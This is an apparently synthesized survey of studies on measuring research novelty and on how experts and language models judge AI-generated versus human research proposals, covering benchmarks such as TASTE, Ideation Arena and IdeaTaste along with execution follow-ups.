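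RAG-Novelty's success owed little to comparing papers with earlier work. When Liu and Zhai replaced the information about similar papers with information retrieved for another paper chosen at random, the correlations stayed at 0.68 and 0.58. The system also failed to detect an exact copy of the paper among the earlier work. It was probably judging quality from the title and abstract, which works because reviewers' novelty scores closely follow quality. For at least 93.5% of the papers, a high or low novelty rating matched the decision to accept or reject. Reviewers also rated "novelty and significance" together on the form, so even a perfect measure of novelty would not have matched their answers.

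Experts also disagree about novelty. Liu and colleagues tested their embedding measure on 93 research ideas rated by experts. Two experts gave the same idea the same novelty score only 19.6% of the time, and came within one point 49.1% of the time. Two people choosing at random from five neighbouring scores would agree about as often, at 20% and 52%. The measure's correlation with the average rating was 0.37, which may therefore be close to the highest any measure could reach with such ratings, though with 93 ideas the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.5.

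Agreement improves when experts compare an idea with the same earlier papers. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025), two of the paper's authors judged ideas against the most relevant papers a search had found, and reached a kappa of 0.64. This rose to 0.68 when they could use only those papers and had to answer "novel" or "not novel". In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper. Co-authors probably share a view of what novelty means, so unrelated experts might agree less. Still, much of the usual disagreement may come from experts having different earlier work in mind.

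### How novel papers fare in citations

Wang and colleagues followed the citations of 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. They called a paper highly novel if its novelty score was in the top 1% of its field. The citation counts of these papers varied 15% more than those of papers without new combinations, and their odds of being among the most cited 1% were 40% higher. If a paper without new combinations has a 1% chance of reaching that group, a highly novel paper has a chance of about 1.4%, so nearly all highly novel papers still miss it.

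In the first three years, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to do so. Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors (average recent citations per article) 18% lower than those of comparable papers, and much of their citation success came from other fields.

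These results depend on the score that matched expert tags poorly, so they may describe papers that connect distant fields more than papers that experts would call novel. According to Bornmann and colleagues, the published version also counts a new pair only if later papers reuse it within three years. This condition could favour combinations that caught on, and so exaggerate the long-term success of new combinations.

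If the pattern is right, a model trained on early citations will learn to undervalue this kind of work. Tong and colleagues' test on papers from 2025, for example, counts citations only from the period when highly novel papers lag behind. The effect on overall accuracy would be small, since only about 2% of random pairs would contain exactly one highly novel paper. But the errors would affect the papers that someone looking for breakthroughs most wants to find. Longer citation windows would help, but they require older training papers, which would make the model more out of date.

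Variance also remains a problem, however long we wait. Suppose a safe project will certainly get 50 citations, while a risky one has an 80% chance of 10 citations and a 20% chance of 400. The risky project has a higher expected total, at 88, but the safe one wins four comparisons out of five, so a model trained to pick the more cited paper will choose it. Pairwise labels record which paper won but not by how much, so they favour reliable, modest success over rare, large success, even when the goal is to maximise expected citations.

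### Searching for earlier work

Language models can also check novelty more like a careful reviewer would, by looking for papers that already did the same thing. *OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in four steps. First, a language model extracts a paper's central task and up to three claimed contributions, and writes 6 to 12 search queries. A search engine then retrieves earlier papers, which the system filters by relevance. Next, the model compares the full text of each remaining paper with the claimed contributions. Finally, a program assembles the results into a report.

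For one paper on training AI agents, the search returned 2,328 results, which the filters cut to 73. For each comparison, the model answers that the earlier paper can refute the claim of novelty, that it can't, or that the answer is unclear. To answer that it can, the model must quote matching passages from both papers, and a program checks that the quotations exist. If they don't, the answer changes to "cannot refute". This protects authors from invented accusations, but "cannot refute" may then mean that the claim is new, that the overlap is partial, that the model misquoted its evidence, or that the search missed the relevant paper.

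The system can't read figures or reliably interpret equations, so it may miss a contribution that consists of a new proof or a new network design. It also compares the paper with only one earlier paper at a time. If a contribution combines known ideas from two papers, neither paper alone may be enough to refute its novelty, much as with the planted claims that the embedding measures failed on.

Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 submissions to ICLR 2026 but have not yet measured how well it agrees with reviewers. Even a report with good evidence might not match experts' views. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for reviews written by language models, checked whether reviewers' statements about novelty had support in the literature. Several automated reviewers scored about as well as humans, but according to *PRISM*, this does not mean they agreed with humans about which papers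 were novel.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) show how much a search can miss in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 research documents written by language models contained plagiarism, and to look for the source. Of these documents, 36 were new proposals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and 14 were examples that earlier studies had published of their own systems' work. The experts scored each document from 1 for completely original to 5 for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit.

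Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. The figure was 36% when it included cases where the authors couldn't be reached. One proposal described a "resonance graph" for measuring how uncertain a language model is. It matched an existing method that used a weighted adjacency matrix, an ordinary table of how strongly items are connected. Experts in an earlier study had rated the system's ideas as more novel than human ones and had not noticed the match.

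The generating system's own check searched the literature and discarded about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 published papers. Given the source paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each recognised about 89% of the copies. When the models had to search for the source themselves, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 51.3% and GPT-4o caught 68.5%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a literature search system, caught none of the 36 copies they received. The main difficulty was finding the right paper. Newer models may search better. Because every document in this test was a copy, the results don't show how often the tools would wrongly flag original work.

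The 24% is also hard to interpret because Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask experts to search human-written proposals in the same way for comparison, and people also reinvent existing methods. Telling experts to assume plagiarism may have made them too ready to find it, and in four cases the source authors lowered a score by at least two points. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources. The study is good evidence that a high novelty rating from an expert who hasn't searched for earlier work can be badly wrong.

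### Novel research that nobody needs

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not measure significance. The 15,613 journals in Uzzi and colleagues' data form about 122 million possible pairs, and many of them are probably rare because few questions require both journals. A study of whether syphilis cases vary with the colour of a clinic's doors would combine sources that rarely appear together, differ greatly from earlier texts and have no prior work for a search to find, but it would not answer a question people care about.

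Research can also be significant without being very novel. If doctors prescribe a drug based on one trial, a second trial with the same design could matter a great deal, especially if it finds no benefit. Bornmann and colleagues' results suggest that such work would score low for novelty, since papers with higher commonness-based scores got fewer tags for confirmations and null results. Rewarding a model for novelty could therefore lead it to propose the study of clinic doors over the second trial.

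Novelty matters to significance in one way, because repeating a well-established result usually adds little. A good search for earlier work can remove such duplicates from a list of proposals. Choosing among the rest requires judging which questions need answers, and a proposal's distance from earlier work provides no information about that.

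## What happens when experts compare research ideas from language models and from people?

No program can yet compute which of two research proposals matters more, so several research groups have asked experts to compare them. In the most thorough experiment, experts rated a language model's proposals above those of researchers when they read the proposals, but not after other researchers had carried out the projects.

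### The Stanford study of proposals

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers for *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* All worked in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas; 24 did both. The writers, mostly PhD students, had ten days and spent 5.5 hours on average. Each received $300, plus $1,000 if their idea finished in the top five.

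All the ideas were about prompting (designing instructions for language models) and covered seven topics, including factuality, coding and social bias. Each writer chose a topic, and Si and colleagues had their system produce an idea on the same topic. Without this matching, reviewers might have compared the topics that people and models prefer rather than their ideas.

Writing style could also have revealed which proposals came from the system. The writers and the system therefore filled in the same template, which asked for a problem, a motivation, a method, a step-by-step experiment plan and a fallback plan. A language model then rewrote every proposal in a uniform style, and the first author checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts told the two kinds apart 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The system's proposals were still longer, averaging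 1,186 words compared with 902 for the human ones.

The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. It searched for related papers, wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Because the model's ranking might miss the best ideas, the first author also chose 49 of its proposals by hand. The model had ranked 17 of these at the top too. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

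| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas, ranked by the model | Model ideas, chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.86 | 5.62 | 5.78 |
| Excitement | 4.56 | 5.18 | 5.45 |
| Feasibility | 6.53 | 6.30 | 6.41 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.57 |
| Overall | 4.69 | 4.83 | 5.32 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point. Its lead in excitement was less secure, since for the ideas that the model ranked itself, it was no longer significant when each idea counted as one data point. Feasibility and expected effectiveness did not differ significantly.

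In their comments, reviewers often criticised the model's proposals for vague methods, unsuitable datasets and unrealistic assumptions, and described many human ideas as small steps that would probably work. Yet their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with feasibility, compared with 0.73 with novelty and 0.85 with excitement.

Reviewers also disagreed a lot. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked how often the groups agreed on which ideas belonged near the top and which near the bottom. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, 66.0% for NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR reviewers in 2024. A single rating is therefore weak evidence about an idea, although an average over 49 ideas is more reliable. Some of the system's ideas may also have been less novel than they seemed, since Gupta and Pruthi later matched one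 of its proposals to an existing method.

The model's ideas were also repetitive, even though the prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct, where an idea counted as a duplicate if its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with that of an earlier idea. Each new batch contained a smaller share of new ideas, so generating thousands more would have added little.

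### Carrying out the ideas

Si and colleagues had limited the study to prompting so that other researchers would have the resources to test the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) report on 43 researchers who did so. Each researcher named the topics they could work on and received a random proposal on one of those topics, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 model ideas.

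The researchers had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, which took them 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets and baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), but not the proposed method. Another 58 researchers then wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. The table compares the scores of the same 43 ideas before and after execution.

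| Measure | Human ideas, before → after | Change | Model ideas, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The scores of the model's ideas fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas started ahead on every measure and finished behind, but none of the final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. When each of the 181 reviews counts separately, the human ideas have a significant lead on everything except novelty, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent evidence. It is therefore safer to conclude that the model's ideas lost their advantage than that they ended up worse.

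The drop doesn't seem to come from poorer work by the people who received the model's ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects almost equally for faithfulness to the proposal (6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for model ideas) and gave both 3.58 out of 5 for code quality. Stricter reviewers don't explain the drop either, because they would have lowered the scores of human ideas just as much.

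Luck in the first reviews probably explains part of the model ideas' larger drop in scores. The 24 model ideas that people carried out had scored above the average for model ideas in the first study, and the 19 human ideas had mostly scored slightly below the human average. If the first reviewers had been too generous to those 24 and too harsh on those 19, a second set of reviews would narrow the gap even if nobody had carried out the ideas. Judging by the first study's averages for all ideas, this could account for up to about half of the model ideas' extra drop in overall score, but only about a tenth of their extra drop in novelty.

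### What reviewers noticed only after execution

Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a model's idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. After execution, reviewers could see whether the method worked. One project tested a method for making a model's answers more empathetic. The method did little better than simply asking for empathy, and a reviewer gave this as a reason for a low overall score.

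Reviewers of the finished papers also looked much more closely at the experiments. They pointed out missing baselines, unusual metrics, high computing costs and a lack of analysis of why a method worked. Some of these faults were already in the proposals, whose experiment plans listed the baselines and metrics. But reviewers who spent about half an hour on a plan had rarely commented on them.

Some model ideas also called for work that was impractical to carry out. One proposed asking native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer had praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same kind of substitution in six of the 24 model ideas and none of the human ones. These substitutions explain only a small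 part of the gap, because the model ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores when Si and colleagues excluded those six.

The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because a method doesn't become less original when it fails. The later reviewers took longer, averaging 52 minutes, and may have found more related work. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of the project overall.

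### Newer models compared with one another

Experts prefer proposals written by more recent models to those written by older ones. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers. For each proposal, systems were given the titles and abstracts of the references in one of 2,191 published papers and told to propose a new method. An expert then read two systems' proposals, without knowing their sources, and chose between them on novelty, feasibility, significance, specificity and overall quality. Experts judged overall quality by which idea they would rather invest time and resources in.

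The votes are converted into ratings by the method described earlier for pairwise comparisons, here on the Elo scale used in chess. GPT-5.1 came first with 1,294 points, while GPT-4o, from 2024, had 830. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means experts would prefer GPT-5.1's proposal about 94% of the time. The software around a model can also affect its rating. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 1,100 on its own and 1,277 inside AI-Researcher, a system that drafts several directions, selects one and develops it. But the other four systems built on DeepSeek V3.2 scored lower than the model alone.

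The ranking is stable, because each system took part in hundreds of comparisons. When *Ideation Arena* recalculated it many times using random halves of the experts, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the original. Individual votes are much less reliable. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, with ties counting as half. The paper also gives a chance-corrected agreement of 0.61, which is hard to reconcile with such a low percentage.

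It is less clear what the stable ranking measures. The systems' ratings on the five criteria correlated above 0.95 with one another, so asking experts about each criterion separately added little information. Overall quality correlated especially strongly with specificity. The top proposals contained equations, algorithms and detailed experiment plans, while the weakest read like abstracts. Detail can show that an idea has been thought through, but a model can also easily produce it for a method that won't work.

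Length had a smaller effect. Between systems with similar ratings, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time on overall quality and 52.8% on novelty. If the Stanford reviewers had a similar preference for length, the extra length of the model's proposals probably explains little of their lead in novelty.

The votes don't show whether newer models have caught up with people, since *Ideation Arena* included no human proposals. No one carried out the ideas either, so GPT-5.1 might be better at finding good projects, writing convincing proposals, or both.

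### Similar ideas from different models

Experts who read one or two proposals at a time can't see how much a model repeats itself. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) looked for repetition by comparing large collections of ideas. They took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal Nature Communications. A language model summarised each paper's idea as a motivation and a method, and identified four to eight earlier papers that might have inspired it. Nine other models or model versions then proposed ideas from the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers.

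GPT-5.4-mini gave each idea two labels, each with seven possible categories. One label described the opportunity, such as a contradiction, a missing explanation, a lack of evidence or a disconnect between two bodies of work. The other described the method, such as formal derivation, building a tool, optimisation or combining existing approaches.

A disconnect between existing lines of work was the starting point for 12.1% of human ideas and, depending on the model, 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas from the nine models. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of model ideas. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human mix of starting points, but about 35% of its ideas would have needed a different starting-point label to match it.

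The models' methods were also formulaic. In one-sentence summaries of the ideas from two models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, "integrate" was the main verb 34.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for human ideas. People more often replaced one part of an existing method or separated two things that earlier work had combined. Given the same earlier papers, the two models produced ideas more similar to each other's than to the human idea. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode strengthened the pattern, and it looked for disconnected work 71.1% of the time, up from 49.7%.

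The design may exaggerate the difference. Models received a handful of papers and instructions to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that connect the papers. Chen, Zhao and Cohan found the same preference with other prompts, but human researchers don't start from such a list. They also learn from failed experiments, conversations with colleagues and problems with their own tools. The human ideas came from published papers, so they had already been tested and reviewed, and may have changed in the process.

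The study also does not show that the model ideas were worse. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones, although Sonnet's ideas had the same bias towards connecting existing work. A project that combines two methods can be excellent. But if thousands of researchers ask models for ideas, they may get many versions of the same few projects, and an expert who rates each one separately would have no reason to give it a lower score.

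### Did people submit their best ideas?

The Stanford comparison may have been unfair to people. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, so their submissions were closer to their typical ideas than to their best. Si and colleagues accept this and, in response, planned a comparison with papers accepted at a 2024 conference. They generated and stored the model ideas before those papers came out.

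In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared proposals from newer models with papers that researchers published between January and August 2026. They limited six models to literature from before 2026 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science. In a blind review, experts rated the models' proposals below the published papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success.

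This is a harder test than the Stanford one, and perhaps too hard, because people's failed ideas rarely become papers, while the models' proposals were not filtered in this way. Some of the six models were also small and inexpensive, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The human ideas in these studies range from ones invented in a few days to finished papers, and that choice may affect the results as much as the choice of model.

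Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely the proposals resembled what researchers went on to do. On average, the proposals matched the ideas in the 2026 papers only 18% as well as those papers matched one another. Experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no paper. The experts may have been right, or they may have preferred directions that were already popular and undervalued good ones that everyone had overlooked.

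### Ratings from group leaders in many sciences

The comparisons so far come mainly from computer science. Si and colleagues say that their method should work in other fields, but that the results might differ. *Ideation Arena* ran trials in biology and physics, each with only four experts, and GPT-5.1 again beat GPT-4o.

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, tested a system called SciMuse across far more of science. They asked 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society to rate GPT-4's ideas for collaborations with an unnamed colleague. All but six of the leaders worked in the natural sciences, broadly defined. The 4,451 ratings averaged 2.40 on a scale from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The most common rating was 1, but about a quarter of the ideas received a 4 or 5.

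Gu and Krenn also tested whether aiming for citations makes ideas more interesting. For some ideas, they gave GPT-4 a pair of concepts that a neural network predicted would attract many citations if researchers combined them. For others, they chose the pair at random. The ideas with high predicted citations scored 2.35 and the random ones 2.45. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but there was no sign that predicted citations helped. Ideas involving concepts that were already highly cited also tended to receive lower ratings.

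For a human comparison, seven PhD students wrote 148 ideas for six of the group leaders, all in fields related to physics. They had ten minutes per idea and no internet access. Their ideas averaged 2.47, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for GPT-5.2, a much newer model that Gu and Krenn added in a later version of the paper. The margins of error are larger than these differences, so the test can't show which source was best, but it suggests any improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 was modest on this measure.

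Rating how interesting an idea is also differs from judging its significance. Gu and Krenn define an interesting idea as one that deserves further thought, and point out that an important idea can be too obvious to be interesting. Group leaders gave ideas lower ratings when the proposed collaborator's work was further from their own, possibly because they were less interested in distant fields or because the ideas were worse.

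### A rating of an untested idea is a forecast

An expert who rates a proposal is predicting how the project will turn out, even if not asked to. Suppose one project has a 30% chance of working and would deserve a 7 if it did and a 3 if it didn't. Its expected score is 4.2. A more cautious project with an 80% chance of a 5 and a 20% chance of a 3 has an expected score of 4.6. A reviewer who assumes both will work gives them 7 and 5, and so prefers the first project even though its expected score is lower.

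The comments in the Stanford studies suggest that some reviewers made this mistake, and that it favoured the model's ideas because they were more ambitious and less practical. But this can't be the whole explanation, because on the first review form reviewers specifically predicted how effective the method was likely to be, and those forecasts were also far too high for the model's ideas. Asking experts to rate the probability and value of success separately might help, but they would still have to estimate the probability well.

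Using more reviewers would reduce random disagreement but wouldn't correct an error the reviewers share. Suppose a model's idea will score 4.1 after execution and a person's will score 4.8, but reviewers expect 6.0 and 4.8 on average, as in the follow-up study. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 1.7, the model's idea will wrongly get the higher score about 69% of the time with one reviewer per idea, and about 94% of the time with ten. A predictor trained on such ratings would learn the same error.

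Language models may make similar errors when they judge ideas. In *HindSight* (2026), generated ideas that a model rated as more novel were less likely to match later papers, with a correlation of −0.29.

Scores after execution are better evidence about a group of ideas than about any single idea. A good idea can fail because of bad luck or a poor choice of dataset, so one disappointing result doesn't show that the forecast was unreasonable. The Stanford result is informative because reviewers were too optimistic about the model's ideas on average. In most cases, their scores before execution were also only weakly correlated with the scores after. For excitement about the model's ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so ideas rated more exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting afterward.

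Even a rating of the finished work doesn't establish how much the research question mattered. Reviewers in the follow-up gave lower scores to methods that failed to beat their baselines. Scoring this way is sensible when the aim is a better prompting method, but it would penalise important negative results, such as the second drug trial in the previous section.

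## Can models pick the proposals that experts prefer, or that later succeed?

A model could help researchers choose between proposals by predicting which one experts would prefer or which one will turn out better. These predictions can differ. In Si and colleagues' studies, experts preferred the language model's ideas before other researchers carried them out, but not afterwards. In 2026, several groups tested models on one of these two predictions.

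### How TASTE collects experts' preferences

Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark for AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. Many projects in this field concern risks from systems that don't exist yet, so often no measurement could show which of two projects was the better choice. TASTE therefore treats researchers' preferences as the right answers.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for fellows in a four-month programme at the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted each proposal. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, which several rounds of automated selection reduced to three. One round favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, because Baig and colleagues had found that resemblance roughly indicated quality. The final set has 135 proposals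 of about 200 to 250 words, three for each of 45 questions.

Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, with four researchers rating each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher), and reported weak, medium or strong confidence for each question. They had 90 minutes for each set of five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. Pairs then spent an hour discussing their disagreements on that set, and each researcher revised their scores.

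Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. The table shows how often they preferred the same proposal. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Confidence of the first researcher | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
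| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Across all confidence levels, agreement fell slightly after discussion. At strong confidence it rose from 59% to 68%, so discussion may have helped researchers who were confident afterwards, but there were fewer than 80 such comparisons at each stage and the rise could be due to chance.

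The recorded discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 23% of disagreements, researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct a misreading, but researchers who weigh importance differently may still disagree once they understand each other.

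### What the filters remove

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had strong confidence about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. The two proposals could answer different questions, because researchers scored everything on the same scale. Each of the ten researchers scored about 54 proposals, which gives roughly 14,000 possible pairs, but only 166 met both conditions. Baig and colleagues then limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

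Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they compared a score for each from researchers outside the original discussion, ignoring ties. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The 77% estimate depends on which pairs they removed to enforce the limit of ten, and ranged from 70% to 82% when they removed pairs at random.

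The filters don't check whether other researchers agree with a label, so high agreement isn't guaranteed. But Baig and colleagues used the same data to check that the filters raised agreement, so agreement may be slightly lower for new proposals.

Filtering removes close comparisons, as Tong and colleagues' minimum citation gaps did. It also removes many pairs on which researchers disagree because their priorities differ. Without the filters, agreement was close to 50%, so researchers had little shared preference for a model to predict on most pairs of these proposals. A high score on TASTE would show that a model can recognise clear differences in quality, but someone choosing among several good proposals usually faces smaller differences.

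Only six of the ten researchers supplied labels, and one of them supplied 38 of the 92. A model's score could therefore depend heavily on how well it matches that person's taste.

### How models score on TASTE

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models at their highest reasoning settings. They showed each model both proposals, asked for the probability that researchers preferred each one, and averaged its answers over both orders of presentation. Accuracy ranged from about 41% to 60%, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest.

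With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so Fable 5's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real margin is probably wider because many pairs share a proposal. Fable 5 also scored highest of the 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the luckiest would have scored about 60% on average. Baig and colleagues reduced the role of luck somewhat by averaging over two versions of the prompt.

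There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess. As it reasoned for longer, its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% in one test and from 46% to 58% in a second, where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both tests. The results still aren't enough to rank the models.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is harder to attribute to luck. But the researchers behind that estimate had discussed the proposals with a colleague, and the models had not. On pairs from different questions with strong confidence and a two-point gap, researchers agreed with one another 59% of the time before discussion and 79% afterwards. The gap therefore suggests that the best model trails researchers who have discussed the proposals, but not necessarily researchers judging alone.

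Fable 5 also did much better when the two proposals in a pair answered different questions. It was right on 69% of those 74 pairs, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues had told researchers to ignore how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did so well enough. The models received the same instruction, but their explanations suggest that how well the proposals answered the question still drove 42% of their predictions on same-question pairs. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but a score far below 50% suggests that a model is consistently applying the wrong criterion, which should be easier to correct than a lack of judgement.

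Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences helped some of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like.

### Learning one researcher's taste

TASTE discards most disagreements, while Fan and colleagues try to learn from them. They assume that researchers can share an assessment of a proposal and still prefer different ones. A language model first scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. These scores are the same for everyone. The system then predicts a researcher's choice between proposals A and B from

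U = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments from rules,

where each *x* is A's score minus B's on one criterion and each *w* is the weight that criterion gets. The prediction is A if U is positive and B if it is negative.

Suppose A scores one point higher on novelty, B scores one point higher on generality, and they tie on everything else. A researcher who weights novelty at 0.6 and generality at 0.3 has U = 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and chooses A. Someone with the weights reversed has U = −0.3 and chooses B. The rules handle preferences that fixed weights can't express, such as valuing novelty in general but disliking novel proposals that depend on hardware nobody has built.

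Fifteen comparisons are too few to learn all this from scratch, so the system starts with a population mapping, a set of weights and rules meant to reflect preferences in the field as a whole. Fan and colleagues improve the scoring and the mapping with a method called Privileged Hindsight Distillation. One copy of the system, the student, is given only what was known when someone could have proposed the project. A teacher model also gets later results, follow-up work, citations and other information about what happened afterward. The teacher uses the student's mistakes to revise the student's scoring guide, rules and notes. Fan and colleagues reject any revision that gives away later information, and keep the rest only if the student improves on proposals it hasn't been given before. The student then evaluates new proposals using the revised instructions, without any later evidence.

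The labels for the population mapping come from a panel of language models that saw the later evidence, not from a survey of the field, so the mapping reflects what those models think the field should have preferred. On these labels, the method raised GPT-5.5's swap-consistent accuracy from 0.667 to 0.833. All the reported scores on this test are multiples of one thirtieth, so the test probably contained only 30 pairs.

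The system learns individual taste by adjusting the population weights for each researcher and adding personal rules. It keeps a rule only if the rule helps predict comparisons temporarily set aside. Each of the seven quantum researchers gave 15 comparisons for training and 10 for testing. The score is swap-consistent accuracy, with more weight on choices the researcher was confident about.

| Method | Score on the seven researchers |
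|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Best competing method | 0.642 |
| Population mapping alone | 0.680 |
| Population mapping with personal weights | 0.679 |
| Full method, with personal weights and rules | 0.693 |

Personalisation therefore added only 0.013 on average, or about one more correct answer across the 70 test pairs. Most of the advantage over the other methods came from the shared criteria and the population mapping. When Fan and colleagues started from the citation-trained Scientific Judge instead of their own mapping, the final score was 0.644.

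Personal feedback made more difference with a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini. The score rose from 0.538 with no comparisons to 0.613 with all 15, but the rise wasn't steady, and the score was higher after 13 comparisons than after 15.

An average can also hide large effects on a few people. Two researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, so a single population mapping must be wrong about one of them each time. The full method predicted more of these conflicting choices than personal weights alone did. Personalisation may matter mainly for researchers whose taste differs from their field's, and a study of seven people can't show how common such researchers are.

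Fan and colleagues then let 20 researchers from quantum science, computer science, statistics and medicine explore proposals with the system, and compared its rankings with those of a model that simply read each researcher's past choices. When the two rankings disagreed and researchers engaged more with one of the competing proposals (by inspecting it, refining it or deciding to pursue it), they favoured the system's choice 68.4% of the time. The system therefore found proposals that suited people, but nobody tested whether those projects would succeed.

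### Predicting which method will work

If two methods have the same measurable goal, researchers can check a model's prediction of which is better against experimental results. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas in natural language processing. Each pair came from one of 724 leaderboards, which are public tables of how well different methods score on the same test. The model received the goal and descriptions of both ideas, without their results, and predicted which scored higher.

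Before training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was right in both orders for 20.1% of the test pairs, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Training it on the winners raised this to 77.1%. GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. The trained model scored 70.9% on the pairs with the closest results and about 85% on the others.

This test is easier than a real forecast. Mule and colleagues made sure no idea appeared in both the training and test sets, but the two sets cover the same leaderboards and years. A model could learn from the training pairs that one family of methods had overtaken another and apply that to the test pairs. A forecaster wouldn't yet know which family would win. Mule and colleagues also found that most versions of their model were more accurate when the newer idea was the better one, at least on the easiest pairs. One version trained to explain its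 answers sometimes gave an idea's recency as the reason for its choice, although the descriptions contained no dates.

The trained model scored only 45.7% on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, with results from 2024 onwards. GPT-5 scored 46.0%, and the best version of the trained model scored 49.1%. The cause of the drop is unclear, because these pairs came from both different fields and a different period, and they included very close results. But the best version reached 67.5% on another group's set of 1,750 pairs, which suggests that some of what it learned applies beyond its own leaderboards.

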